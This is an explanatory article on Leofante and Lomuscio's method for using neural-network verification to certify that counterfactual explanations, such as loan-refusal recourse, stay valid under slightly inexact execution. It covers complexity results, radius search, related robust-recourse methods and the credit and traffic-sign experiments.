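# Verification-based robust explanations for human-neural multi-agent systems at Imperial College London

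## Why explanations of neural network decisions can fail the people who use them

Verification-based robust explanations are explanations of a neural network's decisions that come with a mathematical proof that they still hold if the person acting on them does so slightly inexactly. Francesco Leofante and Alessio Lomuscio, computer scientists at Imperial College London, published the method in 2023, first in a three-page abstract, *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems*, and then in a full paper that September, *Robust explanations for human-neural multi-agent systems with formal verification*. They use the term "human-neural multi-agent system" (HNMAS) for a system in which humans and neural-network agents interact towards common goals. A simple example is a person who applies for credit and a network that scores the application.

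### A refused loan

*Robust Explainable AI* (Leofante, 2023), a conference tutorial, uses the example of a fictional applicant, aged 30, who wants to borrow £15,000 over 24 months. The bank runs the application through a neural network and turns the applicant down because the output is "denied". The applicant wants to know why, and what to do about it, but nobody at the bank can easily say. A neural network is a long series of sums and simple functions. Its coefficients, called parameters, are set by training on past cases, and no single parameter stands for a reason.

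In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the Imperial feature article *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, Silverman quotes the statistician Seth Flaxman on a customer who demands to know why a lender refused a home loan. Flaxman thought nobody could yet answer "in any meaningful way" when the decision came from a black-box method such as deep learning.

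A counterfactual explanation avoids this difficulty because it doesn't describe the network's internal workings. It is an altered input that the model classifies differently, so it shows what change would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had asked for £10,000 instead of £15,000. A semi-factual explanation is an altered input that the model classifies the same way. It might show that the bank would still have refused a request for £14,000, which spares the applicant a pointless second attempt. Leofante and Lomuscio call both kinds contrastive explanations.

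Recourse means the steps a person can take to obtain a better decision, and counterfactual explanations are a common way to offer it. To provide recourse, an explanation must at least be valid, meaning that the model assigns it the intended class.

### The nearest way across the boundary

There are usually a great many inputs that would reverse a decision. Most of them are useless as advice (ask for £50), so researchers look for the one that demands the least change. Write M for the model, x_F for the original input, c for the class that M gives it (0 or 1), and d for some measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual explanation x is then the solution of

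$$\arg\min_x \; d(x_F, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x) = 1 - c.$$

Solving this exactly is practical only for some kinds of model, according to Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey from 2024. For models with usable gradients, neural networks among them, most methods solve a relaxed version:

$$\arg\min_x \; \ell(M(x), 1 - c) + \lambda \, d(x_F, x).$$

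The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the desired class, and λ sets how much weight distance carries against that loss. Gradient descent can then start at x_F and move towards that class.

Both versions can return an input on the decision boundary, the surface where the model's output switches. If x is the nearest input with the new class, every input closer to x_F must have the old class, including those just short of x on the line from x_F. So x lies on the boundary, right next to inputs that are refused. In the relaxed version, as Sandra Wachter and colleagues formulated it in 2017, the loss is the squared gap between the model's score and a target score. A common target is the score at which both classes have probability one half, and inputs with that score lie on the boundary.

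Researchers in computer security knew this construction from elsewhere. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it, and the standard way to find one is to look for the smallest change that flips the class. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two procedures are. They treated the model near the input as linear, with score f(x) = wᵀx + b. The smallest step that brings such a score to a target s is

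$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \, w.$$

With suitable settings, Wachter's method takes this step. The DeepFool attack takes the same step with s = 0, and so does an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner when its constant has the right value. With other settings, the solutions differ, but Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on the difference, and these bounds shrink as the original input gets closer to the boundary. They also found that two methods, one from each field, that use a generative model to keep their results realistic solve the same problem if they use the same model and every feature is free to change.

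Later summaries state the finding more strongly than the theorems do. Jiang and colleagues write that popular methods may return explanations "indistinguishable from adversarial examples", and Leofante, in a tutorial, calls them "often indistinguishable". The theorems cover only particular pairs of methods, under chosen settings, with a linear model in place of the network.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but argue that they differ in meaning. The distinction is clear for loans, since a person can understand and act on "ask for £5,000 less" but not on a faint pattern of altered pixels. However, even an intelligible explanation can suggest an amount only a few pounds away from one that would be refused.

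### Four things that can move

An explanation that lies on the model's decision boundary would do no harm if nothing changed. Jiang and colleagues sort the literature by what changes: the way a person carries out the advice, the model's parameters, the choice among equally good models, or the original input.

People rarely follow advice exactly. In Leofante's seminar version of *Robust Explainable AI* (2023), the explanation specifies a loan of £10,000, the applicant asks for £9,900, and the bank refuses. The refusal is odd because a smaller loan ought to be safer for the bank, and it gives the applicant good reason to doubt that the £10,000 figure explained anything. Sometimes people cannot follow the advice exactly, as with a recommendation to raise one's salary by £5,342.04. An explanation is robust to noisy execution if it stays valid for every input within a distance δ of it. Leofante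 and Lomuscio set out to prove this property.

Banks also retrain their models as new data come in. Retraining changes the parameters and moves the decision boundary, so an applicant who spends a year living on less and then requests £10,000 may find that the new network rejects the request. According to Leofante, the bank must then either honour the old explanation, although newer data may contradict it, or discard it and upset the customer. An explanation that stays valid through such updates is robust to model changes.

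Explanations can fail even without retraining, because training on one task can produce several models that are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. Researchers call this model multiplicity. One network might approve the £10,000 loan while another, just as accurate on average, refuses it. An explanation that the bank computes from one network may not hold for the other.

Small differences between applications can also lead to very different explanations. In Leofante's tutorial, an applicant who requests £15,000 over 24 months receives an explanation suggesting £13,000 over the same period. A second applicant, who differs only in requesting £16,000, receives one suggesting £10,000 over 12 months. Both explanations may be valid, but near-identical people receive different advice, and someone could exploit this. Leofante cites a 2021 experiment in which Dylan Slack and colleagues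 trained models on lending and violent-crime data. Recourse, meaning the changes a person must make to get a better decision, looked fair across groups. But a small perturbation of the input made the required changes 2 to 20 times smaller for chosen subgroups, and the models lost no accuracy.

Protection against one of these problems does not carry over to the others. Jiang and colleagues report a result by Donato Maragno and co-authors that, at least for linear models, robustness to noisy execution and to model changes are in general independent. Research has also been uneven, with 18 of the 35 methods in the survey dealing with model changes and nine with noisy execution.

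### Proving things about networks

A bank could test an explanation by trying a few hundred nearby applications. If all of them were approved, that would be some evidence for the explanation, but it could still fail on an application the bank didn't try, because a neighbourhood of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. Neural network verification aims to cover the whole neighbourhood.

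Neural network verification is usually applied to ReLU networks. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have. In a local robustness query, the region is a small neighbourhood of one input, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most δ in each pixel, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same. The verifier returns either a proof that the property holds throughout the region or an input that violates it.

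*Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros's overview of work by Lomuscio's group, distinguishes complete verifiers, which in principle always reach an answer, from incomplete ones, which replace the ReLU function with looser approximations. Incomplete verifiers handle large networks better but may fail to reach an answer.

A toy network shows where the difference comes from. Let a single input x range from −1 to 1, and let the output be

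$$y = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where a positive y means "approved". A crude incomplete method bounds each unit separately. Either unit can reach 1, so as far as this method can establish, y might fall to −0.5, and it certifies nothing. In fact the two units are never positive together. A complete verifier can discover this by splitting the problem into cases: for x ≥ 0 the output is 1.5 − x, for x ≤ 0 it is 1.5 + x, and in both cases it stays at or above 0.5. The approval is robust over the whole region.

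Splitting also makes verification difficult, because each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases. Fifty such units allow about a thousand trillion combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Verifiers are usable because they can often rule out most combinations without checking each one.

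Lomuscio's group built Venus and VeriNet, the two verifiers that the 2023 abstract uses. Venus is a complete verifier for ReLU networks. It translates a query into mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation over linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a variable that can only be 0 or 1 records whether a unit is off or on. According to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Assured Autonomy (2018 - 2022)* project page, Venus also prunes its search by exploiting dependencies between units. In the toy network, the second unit must be off whenever the first is on, so a single split settles both. VeriNet instead propagates symbolic bounds on the values through the network, refines them where they are too loose, and searches for violating inputs as it runs. Kouvaros reports that Venus progressed within four years from networks of a few thousand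 nodes to networks of millions, including aircraft systems that Boeing had developed.

### How the two authors' work met

In *Towards Verifiable AI*, Lomuscio describes moving from a doctorate in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, in 1999 to automated verification of multi-agent systems, and then to machine learning models around 2015. Lomuscio is now Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence and leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, which describes its purpose as developing methods and tools "that make AI systems safe to deploy". In 2023 the group was still called Verification of Autonomous Systems.

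Leofante joined Imperial as a research associate in 2020, after a doctorate at Aachen and Genoa, and soon began publishing on verification with Lomuscio. Their joint papers before the fellowship include one on neural networks in aircraft (2021) and one on repairing a network's misclassifications (2022). Both papers were part of a project under Assured Autonomy, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA.

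In August 2022 Leofante began a four-year Imperial College Research Fellowship, worth about £250,000 according to Leofante's CV (2026). The project, described in Leofante's *ConTrust*, aims to extend network verification to produce robust contrastive explanations. The description gives two reasons for this, similarities between the research areas and a lack of effective solutions within explainable AI. The loan example shows the similarity, because checking that the bank would approve every application within £100 of an explanation is a local robustness query, with the explanation in place of the photograph.

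Leofante and Lomuscio were based in different parts of the college. Leofante gave the October 2023 seminar as a member of the Centre for Explainable AI and has been its co-director since 2025. The centre helps to run Imperial College London's *Explainable AI Seminars @ Imperial*, whose organisers describe the subject as lying at the intersection of AI, human-computer interaction and the social sciences. The centre's membership list, on Imperial's *People* page, includes Leofante, Francesca Toni and Antonio Rago, but not Lomuscio. Leofante wrote separate papers on changing models with Toni and Rago. In the 2023 abstract, Leofante and Lomuscio acknowledge funding from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, the Royal Academy of Engineering, which funds Lomuscio's chair, and the Imperial fellowship.

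## How the 2023 method proves that an explanation tolerates imprecise execution

A human-neural multi-agent system contains a loop. In the loan example, the network refuses an application, and the applicant receives an explanation, acts on it and applies again. Unlike most algorithms for generating explanations, Leofante and Lomuscio's method does not assume that the applicant will follow the advice exactly.

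### Fragile explanations can still be true

Leofante and Lomuscio care about small slips in following an explanation partly for a practical reason: an applicant who is refused because of one will trust the network less. They also argue that an explanation that fails for nearby inputs is probably an artefact of the network, and so doesn't represent the logic by which the network classifies. They cite Hancox-Li's *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (2020) for the claim about artefacts.

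Hancox-Li argues that robustness is evidence that an explanation reflects a real pattern in the world. The main cases are explanations that change while the predictions stay the same. In experiments, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola found that slight changes to an input often changed the explanation drastically, even though the model's output remained stable. The explanations came from LIME and Shapley values, two popular methods that fit a simple model around a single decision.

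A fragile counterfactual explanation is different because the prediction itself changes. If the network approves £10,000 and refuses £9,900, it is still true that the bank would have approved £10,000, and anyone with access to the network can confirm it. Hancox-Li grants that an explanation can describe a model accurately without evidence that the model's mechanism reflects the world. Such an explanation is still useful for checking that the model behaves as its mathematics implies.

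An explanation can be fragile even when nothing is wrong with the network. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) proved that, under mild conditions, some arbitrarily small disturbance will always defeat the recourse that takes the least effort. Suppose a bank sensibly approves every request up to £10,000. For someone who asked for £15,000, the nearest counterfactual explanation is exactly £10,000, and a request for £10,001 fails. The explanation has no tolerance, yet it reflects the bank's rule better than any safer figure would. A refusal at £9,900 would be suspicious, but Leofante and Lomuscio's definition of robustness treats failures above and below £10,000 the same way.

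The argument about artefacts is therefore weaker than the practical one, which holds whether or not the explanation is true of the network. However, Hancox-Li adds a point that applies to credit. Rejected applicants tend to take an explanation as a justification, and they expect a justification to rest on real patterns.

### A box around the explanation

Definition 1 in the 2023 abstract concerns a classifier f with two classes and an input x_F to which f gives class 0. Let x be a counterfactual explanation, so that f(x) = 1, or a semi-factual explanation, so that f(x) = 0. Then x is robust to noisy execution up to magnitude δ if

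$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

The ∞-norm is the largest change in any single feature, so the inputs within δ of x form a box, and every feature may be off by as much as δ at once. The robustness radius is the largest δ for which the condition holds.

One δ covers all the features, so they need a common scale. If a bank rescales loan amounts so that £0 to £50,000 becomes 0 to 1, a δ of 0.002 allows an error of £100. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead divide each feature by its standard deviation. In one of their datasets, a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to 1.36 years of age.

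The definition represents the human only through δ. It does not describe which errors people tend to make, and the box may contain applications that nobody could submit, such as one listing 2.5 credit cards.

### Two questions for a verifier

To apply the definition to a network, Leofante and Lomuscio need to determine whether an explanation exists for an input and whether a given explanation is robust up to δ.

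They show that the existence question is NP-complete. In other words, a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and the question is at least as hard as every other question of that sort. For a counterfactual explanation, the short proof is essentially the explanation itself, since running x through the network reveals its class. (Real numbers can have endless digits, so a careful version of the proof lists which ReLU units are on and which are off. Given that list, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable x quickly.)

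An input that violates local robustness around x_F has the other class, so it is a counterfactual explanation. Therefore, as Leofante argues in the seminar slides, finding one within a given distance is as hard as the verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied.

Deciding whether an explanation is robust is coNP-complete, so every "no" answer has a short proof, namely a single refused application inside the box. A "yes" answer is a claim about every point in the box, and nobody knows how to give short proofs of such claims for all networks.

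Both questions become local robustness queries, with different centres:

- For existence, the verifier receives the region of permitted changes around x_F and the property that the class stays 0. A violating input is the explanation that the applicant wants. A proof means that the region contains none.
- For robustness, the verifier receives the box of radius δ around x and the property that the class stays f(x). Here a proof is the welcome outcome, and a violating input is a slip that would spoil the advice.

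The method works with any complete verifier, and Leofante and Lomuscio run Venus and VeriNet as black boxes. An incomplete verifier can also return "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) handles this case for another type of explanation, a set of input features that fixes the decision as long as the other features change only slightly. Any feature the verifier cannot resolve stays in the set, so the explanation remains correct but may be larger than necessary. Treating "unknown" as a failure would be a similar precaution for noisy execution, since the reported radius might then be too small but never too large.

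### Checking an explanation and measuring its radius

One of the two algorithms checks explanations that another method has produced. It takes the explanation, the network and a δ that the user chooses, and runs the robustness query once. It returns either a guarantee or an input for which the explanation fails. The check also works for semi-factual explanations. For example, it can turn "The bank would still refuse £14,000" into a guarantee that the bank would refuse any amount within £100 of that figure.

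The other algorithm generates an explanation and then measures its radius, the largest δ at which the explanation is robust. It first runs the existence query. If the verifier finds a counterfactual explanation, the algorithm runs a binary search over δ, with one robustness query at each step, until it finds the largest value or meets a stopping condition.

Binary search is sound here because the boxes nest. If x is robust up to 0.1, it is also robust up to 0.05, since the smaller box lies inside the larger one. If x fails at 0.15, the input that broke it also lies in every larger box. A single threshold therefore separates the values of δ that pass from the larger ones that fail, and repeatedly halving the interval closes in on it. The verifier has always proved robustness at the lower end of the interval, so stopping early makes the estimate less precise but keeps the guarantee. If random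 testing replaced the verifier, it could miss a failing input and send the search towards values of δ at which the explanation fails.

An illustrative network with two inputs (it isn't from the papers) shows the steps. Its score is

$$s(x) = x_1 + \max(0,\, x_2 - 0.5) - 0.6,$$

and it approves an application if the score is at least 0. An applicant at (0.3, 0.4) scores −0.3, so the network refuses.

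The point (0.65, 0.4) is a counterfactual explanation with a score of 0.05. Its x₂ is below 0.5 and contributes nothing to the score, so the worst execution error lowers x₁ by δ and the score by the same amount. The point is still approved as long as 0.05 − δ ≥ 0, which gives a radius of 0.05.

The point (0.65, 0.7) scores 0.25. Both features count there, so the worst slip lowers each by δ and the score by 2δ, which gives a radius of 0.125. This score is five times that of (0.65, 0.4), but the radius is only two and a half times as large, so a high score is an imperfect guide to robustness.

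A search for the radius of (0.65, 0.7), over values of δ from 0 to 0.2, begins like this:

| δ | Lowest score in the box | Result | Radius now known to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | passes | from 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0.15 | −0.05, at (0.5, 0.55) | fails | from 0.1 to 0.15 |
| 0.125 | 0 | passes | from 0.125 to 0.15 |

The third query happens to test the exact radius, but its result doesn't show that the radius is exact. The search would keep testing larger values, all of which fail, until the interval is short enough. Ten queries would narrow the original range of 0.2 to about 0.0002.

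The search varies δ but keeps x fixed, so it measures the radius only of the explanation the verifier happened to return. It never considers the point (0.9, 0.9), for example, which has a radius of 0.35. Leofante and Lomuscio suggest that users and regulators can use the measured radius to filter explanations, keeping those that are robust for larger δ.

### Advice that a person can act on

A robust explanation is still useless if it requires an applicant to be ten years younger. Leofante and Lomuscio therefore let the procedure change only features marked in advance as mutable, such as education, and not ones such as ethnicity. The region in the existence query can enforce this restriction. An immutable feature's lower and upper bounds both equal its value in x_F, so the verifier cannot return an input that changes it. A feature that can only increase, like age, has its current value as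 the lower bound.

Because Definition 1 lets every feature vary, the restriction raises the question of whether the robustness query should vary immutable features too. If x₁ is immutable in the illustrative network, (0.3, 0.9) is an actionable explanation with a score of 0.1. Its radius is 0.05 if both features can vary and 0.1 if only x₂ can. The larger radius is reasonable for a feature that really is constant, but it would be too generous for one that may drift even though the applicant cannot control it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a borrower who reaches the bank's savings target, but whom the classifier refuses because the borrower's weekly working hours have fallen slightly in the meantime.

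### Other ways to allow for noise

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also take the worst case, but they place the uncertainty in the applicant's features, so their recourse must work for everyone in a neighbourhood of the applicant. If the features don't influence one another, this is the same requirement as Definition 1 apart from the choice of norm, because shifting the applicant by some amount shifts the result of the advice by the same amount. The two requirements differ when one feature causes another, because Definition 1 doesn't account for causal links. For example, if savings depend on income, a drop in income lowers both, and the plausible disturbances form a slanted region instead of a box.

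For a linear classifier that approves when ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ b, they show that robust recourse is ordinary recourse with a stricter threshold. With independent features, the condition becomes

$$\langle w, x \rangle \ge b + \lVert w \rVert^{*} \epsilon,$$

where ε is the tolerance and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. If errors form a box, ‖w‖* is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is why the score at (0.65, 0.7), where both weights are 1, could fall by 2δ.

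Neural networks have no such formula, so the method uses gradients to search for the most damaging disturbance, adjusts the advice, and repeats. The search can get stuck at a disturbance that is only locally the worst, so the result carries no guarantee. In experiments on five datasets, the method worked well for tolerances of 0.001 and 0.01, but at 0.1 and 0.5 an adversarial attack still broke some of the recourse it was meant to protect. Even where the attack failed, a harmful disturbance might have existed. A complete verifier removes that doubt, but the computation is much harder.

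Pawelczyk and another group of co-authors replace the worst case with a probability. In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022), the user chooses how much risk of failure to accept. Leofante's tutorial gives the central quantity, the invalidation rate, as

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[ M(x) - M(x + \varepsilon) \right],$$

where ε is now random noise. For an explanation that the model approves, this is the probability that a noisy version of it fails. The method searches for an input that the model approves, that is close to the original, and whose invalidation rate is near the user's chosen figure. According to Jiang and colleagues, it relies on a first-order approximation of the rate for linear models and Gaussian noise, and exact expressions exist only under narrower assumptions.

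In the illustrative network, suppose that each feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The explanation (0.65, 0.4) then fails about 16% of the time, and (0.65, 0.7) about once in 5,000 attempts. A worst-case test at δ = 0.1 would reject (0.65, 0.4), though some applicants might accept a 16% risk in return for easier advice. The worst-case test also understates how safe (0.65, 0.7) is. The certificate guarantees success only when the noise stays inside the certified box, which happens about 97.5% of the time, but the true success rate is about 99.98%. These percentages depend on the assumption about the noise, which the certificate doesn't need.

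The closest relative of the verification method is robust optimisation, which Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, apply to decision trees, tree ensembles and ReLU networks. Leofante and Lomuscio take an explanation and find its radius. Maragno and colleagues take a radius and find the closest explanation that has it:

$$\min_x \; d(x, x_F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x + s) \ge \tau \;\text{ for all } \lVert s \rVert \le \delta,$$

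where h is the model's score and τ the threshold for approval. The condition covers infinitely many slips s, so the algorithm works with a short list and extends it. A master problem finds the closest input that survives every slip on the list. An adversarial problem then looks for the slip that does the most damage to that input. If it spoils the approval, the slip joins the list and the master problem runs again.

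The illustrative network needs two rounds when δ = 0.125 and distance is the sum of the changes. The master problem first returns (0.6, 0.4), which is on the boundary. The adversarial problem then finds that lowering both features by 0.125 leads to a refusal. The next solution is (0.725, 0.4), which is still accepted when each feature is off by up to 0.125. It has the same radius as (0.65, 0.7) but requires a total change of 0.425 instead of 0.65.

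For a ReLU network, both problems are mixed-integer linear programs, and the adversarial problem amounts to a robustness query. The master problem requires extra computation because each slip on the list adds another copy of the network's variables and constraints. The convergence theorem allows a small tolerance, so the final score may fall below τ by that amount. The resulting advice gives the user ranges, such as any salary from $50,000 to $54,200.

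Virgolin and Fracaros assume people can correct a slip afterwards, and look for explanations that make the correction easy. Maragno and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a person who has only one attempt.

### What the guarantee is worth and who pays for it

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat recourse as something like a contract, where a worst-case guarantee is most valuable. A bank that knows the robustness radius can promise to approve any application within it, without guessing how applicants will err. Without such a margin, the bank must either reject an applicant who has nearly complied or grant a loan that its own model classifies as unsafe, in which case a default could hurt both the bank and the applicant.

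Requiring a larger radius, unlike just measuring it, makes an explanation more demanding, because the advice must then move away from the decision boundary. In the illustrative network, the explanation with the smallest total change, (0.6, 0.4), requires a change of 0.3 and has a radius of zero. For a radius of 0.125, the smallest total change is 0.425, or about 42% more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues derived an upper bound on this relative increase for linear classifiers with independent features. The bound grows in proportion to the tolerance and also increases with the weight that the classifier gives to features the person cannot change.

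Jiang and colleagues caution that researchers understand the trade-off much less well for neural networks, and they cite experiments in which several robust methods often found explanations closer to the original input than non-robust methods did. This can only happen when the non-robust method misses the closest explanation, since adding a requirement can't produce a closer one. Such misses are to be expected because many methods for neural networks rely on gradient search.

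Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proved that a classifier can offer everyone ordinary recourse but no one robust recourse, because it may have no approved region large enough to hold the required neighbourhood. They object to placing the whole burden of robustness on the applicant and propose that the lender share it by training the classifier differently. Their training penalty favours models that are almost linear near the data and rely less on features that people cannot change. In their tests, this generally made robust recourse available to more people. Accuracy fell on two of the five datasets, by up to 3%.

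## What the credit and traffic-sign experiments showed, and how they have been judged since

Leofante and Lomuscio tried their method on a network that scores credit applications and on one that recognises traffic signs. The 2023 abstract describes four experiments and their results in words, but gives no network sizes, values of δ, percentages or run times.

### Credit scoring

Three of the experiments use HELOC, a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition in explainable machine learning. It contains anonymised applications from American homeowners for a home equity line of credit, which lets them borrow against the value of their home. The network sorts applicants into good and bad credit risks.

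In Experiment 1, Leofante and Lomuscio checked explanations generated by the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), which Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues published in 2018. CEM uses gradients to find counterfactual and semi-factual explanations but does not enforce robustness. Leofante and Lomuscio ran a robustness query on each explanation at chosen values of δ. Both kinds of explanation were robust for small δ, but most were not robust for larger δ.

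The direction of this result was certain in advance. Each larger box contains the smaller ones, so the share of explanations that pass can never rise as δ grows. To judge whether CEM's advice is fragile in practice, one would need to compare the δ at which most of it starts to fail with the errors applicants make. The experiment does show that a verifier can separate robust explanations from fragile ones. Leofante and Lomuscio point out that CEM's users have no way of doing this.

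In Experiment 2 the procedure generated its own counterfactual explanations. Their radii were small on average, probably because the verifier returns any approved input it finds, however close it is to the decision boundary. More robust explanations may therefore exist for the same network. A lender who simply discarded explanations with small radii could have nothing to tell many applicants.

Experiment 3 also restricted changes to mutable features. Leofante and Lomuscio report that it produced robust explanations whose suggested changes "are achievable in practice". How achievable they are depends on which features someone marked as mutable. The abstract gives education as an example of a mutable feature and ethnicity as an example of an immutable one, but HELOC, which summarises credit files, contains neither. Its features include the average age of a person's accounts, the number of recent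 credit inquiries and a risk score from an outside source. An applicant can't set that score directly, and whatever improves it will probably change other features too.

The abstract reports no comparison with another method for robust explanations. This was common at the time. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the studies they surveyed used at most two robust methods as baselines.

### Traffic signs in changing light

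Experiment 4 uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of signs taken in varied light and weather. Leofante and Lomuscio trained a convolutional network, a type widely used for images, to recognise the signs. A user chooses a photograph and a range of changes to its contrast and brightness, and the verifier checks whether the network's classification stays the same over the whole range.

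The usual way to model such changes is to multiply every pixel value by a contrast factor α and add a brightness shift β:

$$x'_i = \alpha x_i + \beta.$$

This region has only two dimensions, however many pixels the photograph has. Each new pixel value is a linear function of α and β, so a verifier can treat those two numbers as the network's inputs. A box in pixel space large enough to contain the same changes would also contain images in which some pixels brighten while their neighbours darken. The network might fail on those images, although no change in lighting would produce them.

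If the proof succeeds, the user can move two sliders, one for α and one for β. Each position gives an altered photograph that serves as a semi-factual explanation. If the proof fails, the user gets an example of conditions in which the network misreads the sign.

The traffic-sign experiment tests the robustness of the network's own decision and presents the result in a form that a person can explore. It doesn't test tolerance to human imprecision, because nobody carries out an explanation of this kind. The result could help an engineer who wants to know how dark a street can get before the network fails. The proof covers one photograph, though, and a moving car would have a different view of the sign a moment later.

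### One tolerance for every feature

Rescaling lets all the features share one δ, but people don't miss every target by the same fraction of its range. Suppose that in a credit dataset the outside risk score spans 60 points, the average account age spans 300 months, and the number of inquiries runs from 0 to 20. If the lender rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, a δ of 0.05 allows an error of 3 points, 15 months or one inquiry. An applicant could easily miss a target score by 3 points, but is much less likely to miss a target average account age by 15 months.

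Small values of δ cause a different problem for features that count things. At δ = 0.02, the tolerance for inquiries is 0.4, and since inquiries are whole numbers, the certificate covers no possible mistake in that feature. The radii in Experiment 2 were small on average, so some of those certificates may also cover no possible mistake in such features.

A lender can deal with the differing units without a new algorithm. According to Jiang and colleagues, Virgolin and Fracaros (2023) use domain knowledge to set separate perturbations for each feature. The same idea works with a verifier. Let rᵢ be a realistic error in feature i, and replace the box in Definition 1 with

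$$|x'_i - x_i| \le t \, r_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The boxes still nest as t grows, so a binary search can find the largest safe t. Dividing each feature by its rᵢ and then using the original definition gives the same result. But the lender needs evidence about how far applicants tend to miss each target.

### Missing evidence about people

That evidence is thin. In the 2023 seminar, Leofante cited a 2020 paper by Daniel Björkegren and co-authors to support the claim that people often carry out recourse imprecisely, but the paper is mainly about machine learning that people cannot easily manipulate. Leofante and Lomuscio also assume that fragile explanations damage trust, and they proposed user studies to test this.

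A year later, Jiang and colleagues reported that none of the studies they surveyed included user experiments on the effects of fragile explanations. There is little sign that this has changed. REAL Lab, the group Leofante directs at Imperial, lists its publications up to May 2026, and no title mentions a user study of robustness. However, titles are weak evidence, and another group may have run such a study.

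The certificate is useful to an applicant even if the assumption about trust is wrong. But the broader claim, that robust explanations improve relations between people and neural agents, depends on how people react. Some applicants might not mind a refusal at £9,900 if the bank had warned them that £10,000 was an exact figure.

### A multi-agent system with one classifier

Definition 1 covers one classifier and a box of inputs, with no second agent or sequence of events, although both papers have "multi-agent systems" in their titles.

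For a simple lender, whose network doesn't change and judges every application separately, a proof about the box is enough to establish what will happen when the applicant returns. The proof is not enough if the bank can fund only a hundred loans, because one applicant's success can then cause another's refusal.

Lomuscio has verified behaviour over time in other work. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study agents whose networks carry a memory from one step to the next. They state the required behaviour in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so a specification can require, for example, that an agent always avoids a collision. Their algorithms, which they tested in single-agent and multi-agent environments, combine bound propagation, MILP and adaptive splitting. They verified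 unbounded specifications, which cover runs of any length, for the first time.

A comparable property for credit would be that every refused applicant who follows the advice to within δ is eventually approved. Proving this for a bank with limited funds would require a model of how the bank allocates loans and how applicants respond, and the 2023 method includes neither.

### The nearest error and the most dangerous one

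In July 2026, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues objected in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that methods like Leofante and Lomuscio's examine only the nearest class boundary. In their example, a network correctly recognises a stop sign. The nearest other class is "no passing", but mistaking the sign for a 60 km/h speed limit would be far more dangerous. A user concerned about the speed-limit error learns little from an analysis of the "no passing" boundary.

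The objection applies to the traffic-sign experiments but not to the credit experiments or Definition 1, which involve only two classes and therefore one boundary. A successful traffic-sign certificate is still safe to rely on, because if the network classifies every image in a region as a stop sign, it classifies none of them as a speed limit. However, the user does not get a separate radius for each error. If the network first makes the "no passing" error at a distance of 0.02 and the speed-limit error at 0.09, the ordinary robustness radius is 0.02, and the user never learns the second distance. A verifier could find it with the same binary search by checking only that the score for "stop" stays above the score for "60 km/h".

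Wang and colleagues' method, ViTaX, looks for critical features instead of a radius. The user names a dangerous alternative t to the network's current class y. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score for t. It then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features can all vary by up to ε, with the rest fixed, while the score for t stays below the score for y. In an example with 16 features, the solver rejects the top 16 and the top 8, accepts the top 4, rejects the top 6 and accepts the top 5. Those five features are the explanation, and y is guaranteed to still score higher than t if they change by up to ε.

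This guarantee is narrower than that of Definition 1, which lets every feature vary at once. It also doesn't cover other classes. ViTaX has an optional condition involving them, but Wang and colleagues left it out of their main evaluation, so a third class could overtake y without violating the guarantee.

They compared ViTaX with VeriX, an earlier verification method that finds a set of features which, if they stay fixed, preserve the class against every alternative while the others vary slightly. The averages for a convolutional network on GTSRB were as follows:

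| Measure | ViTaX | VeriX |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Features in the explanation | 31 | 765 |
| Robustness score | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Time | 47 seconds | 1,536 seconds |

Fidelity measures how far the worst change to the chosen features raises the score for the target class t, with a penalty if other classes score higher than t. ViTaX selects features for their influence on t and VeriX has no target, so the measure favours ViTaX by design. ViTaX is also about 33 times faster, which is more impressive, although it solves an easier problem and needs far fewer calls to the solver.

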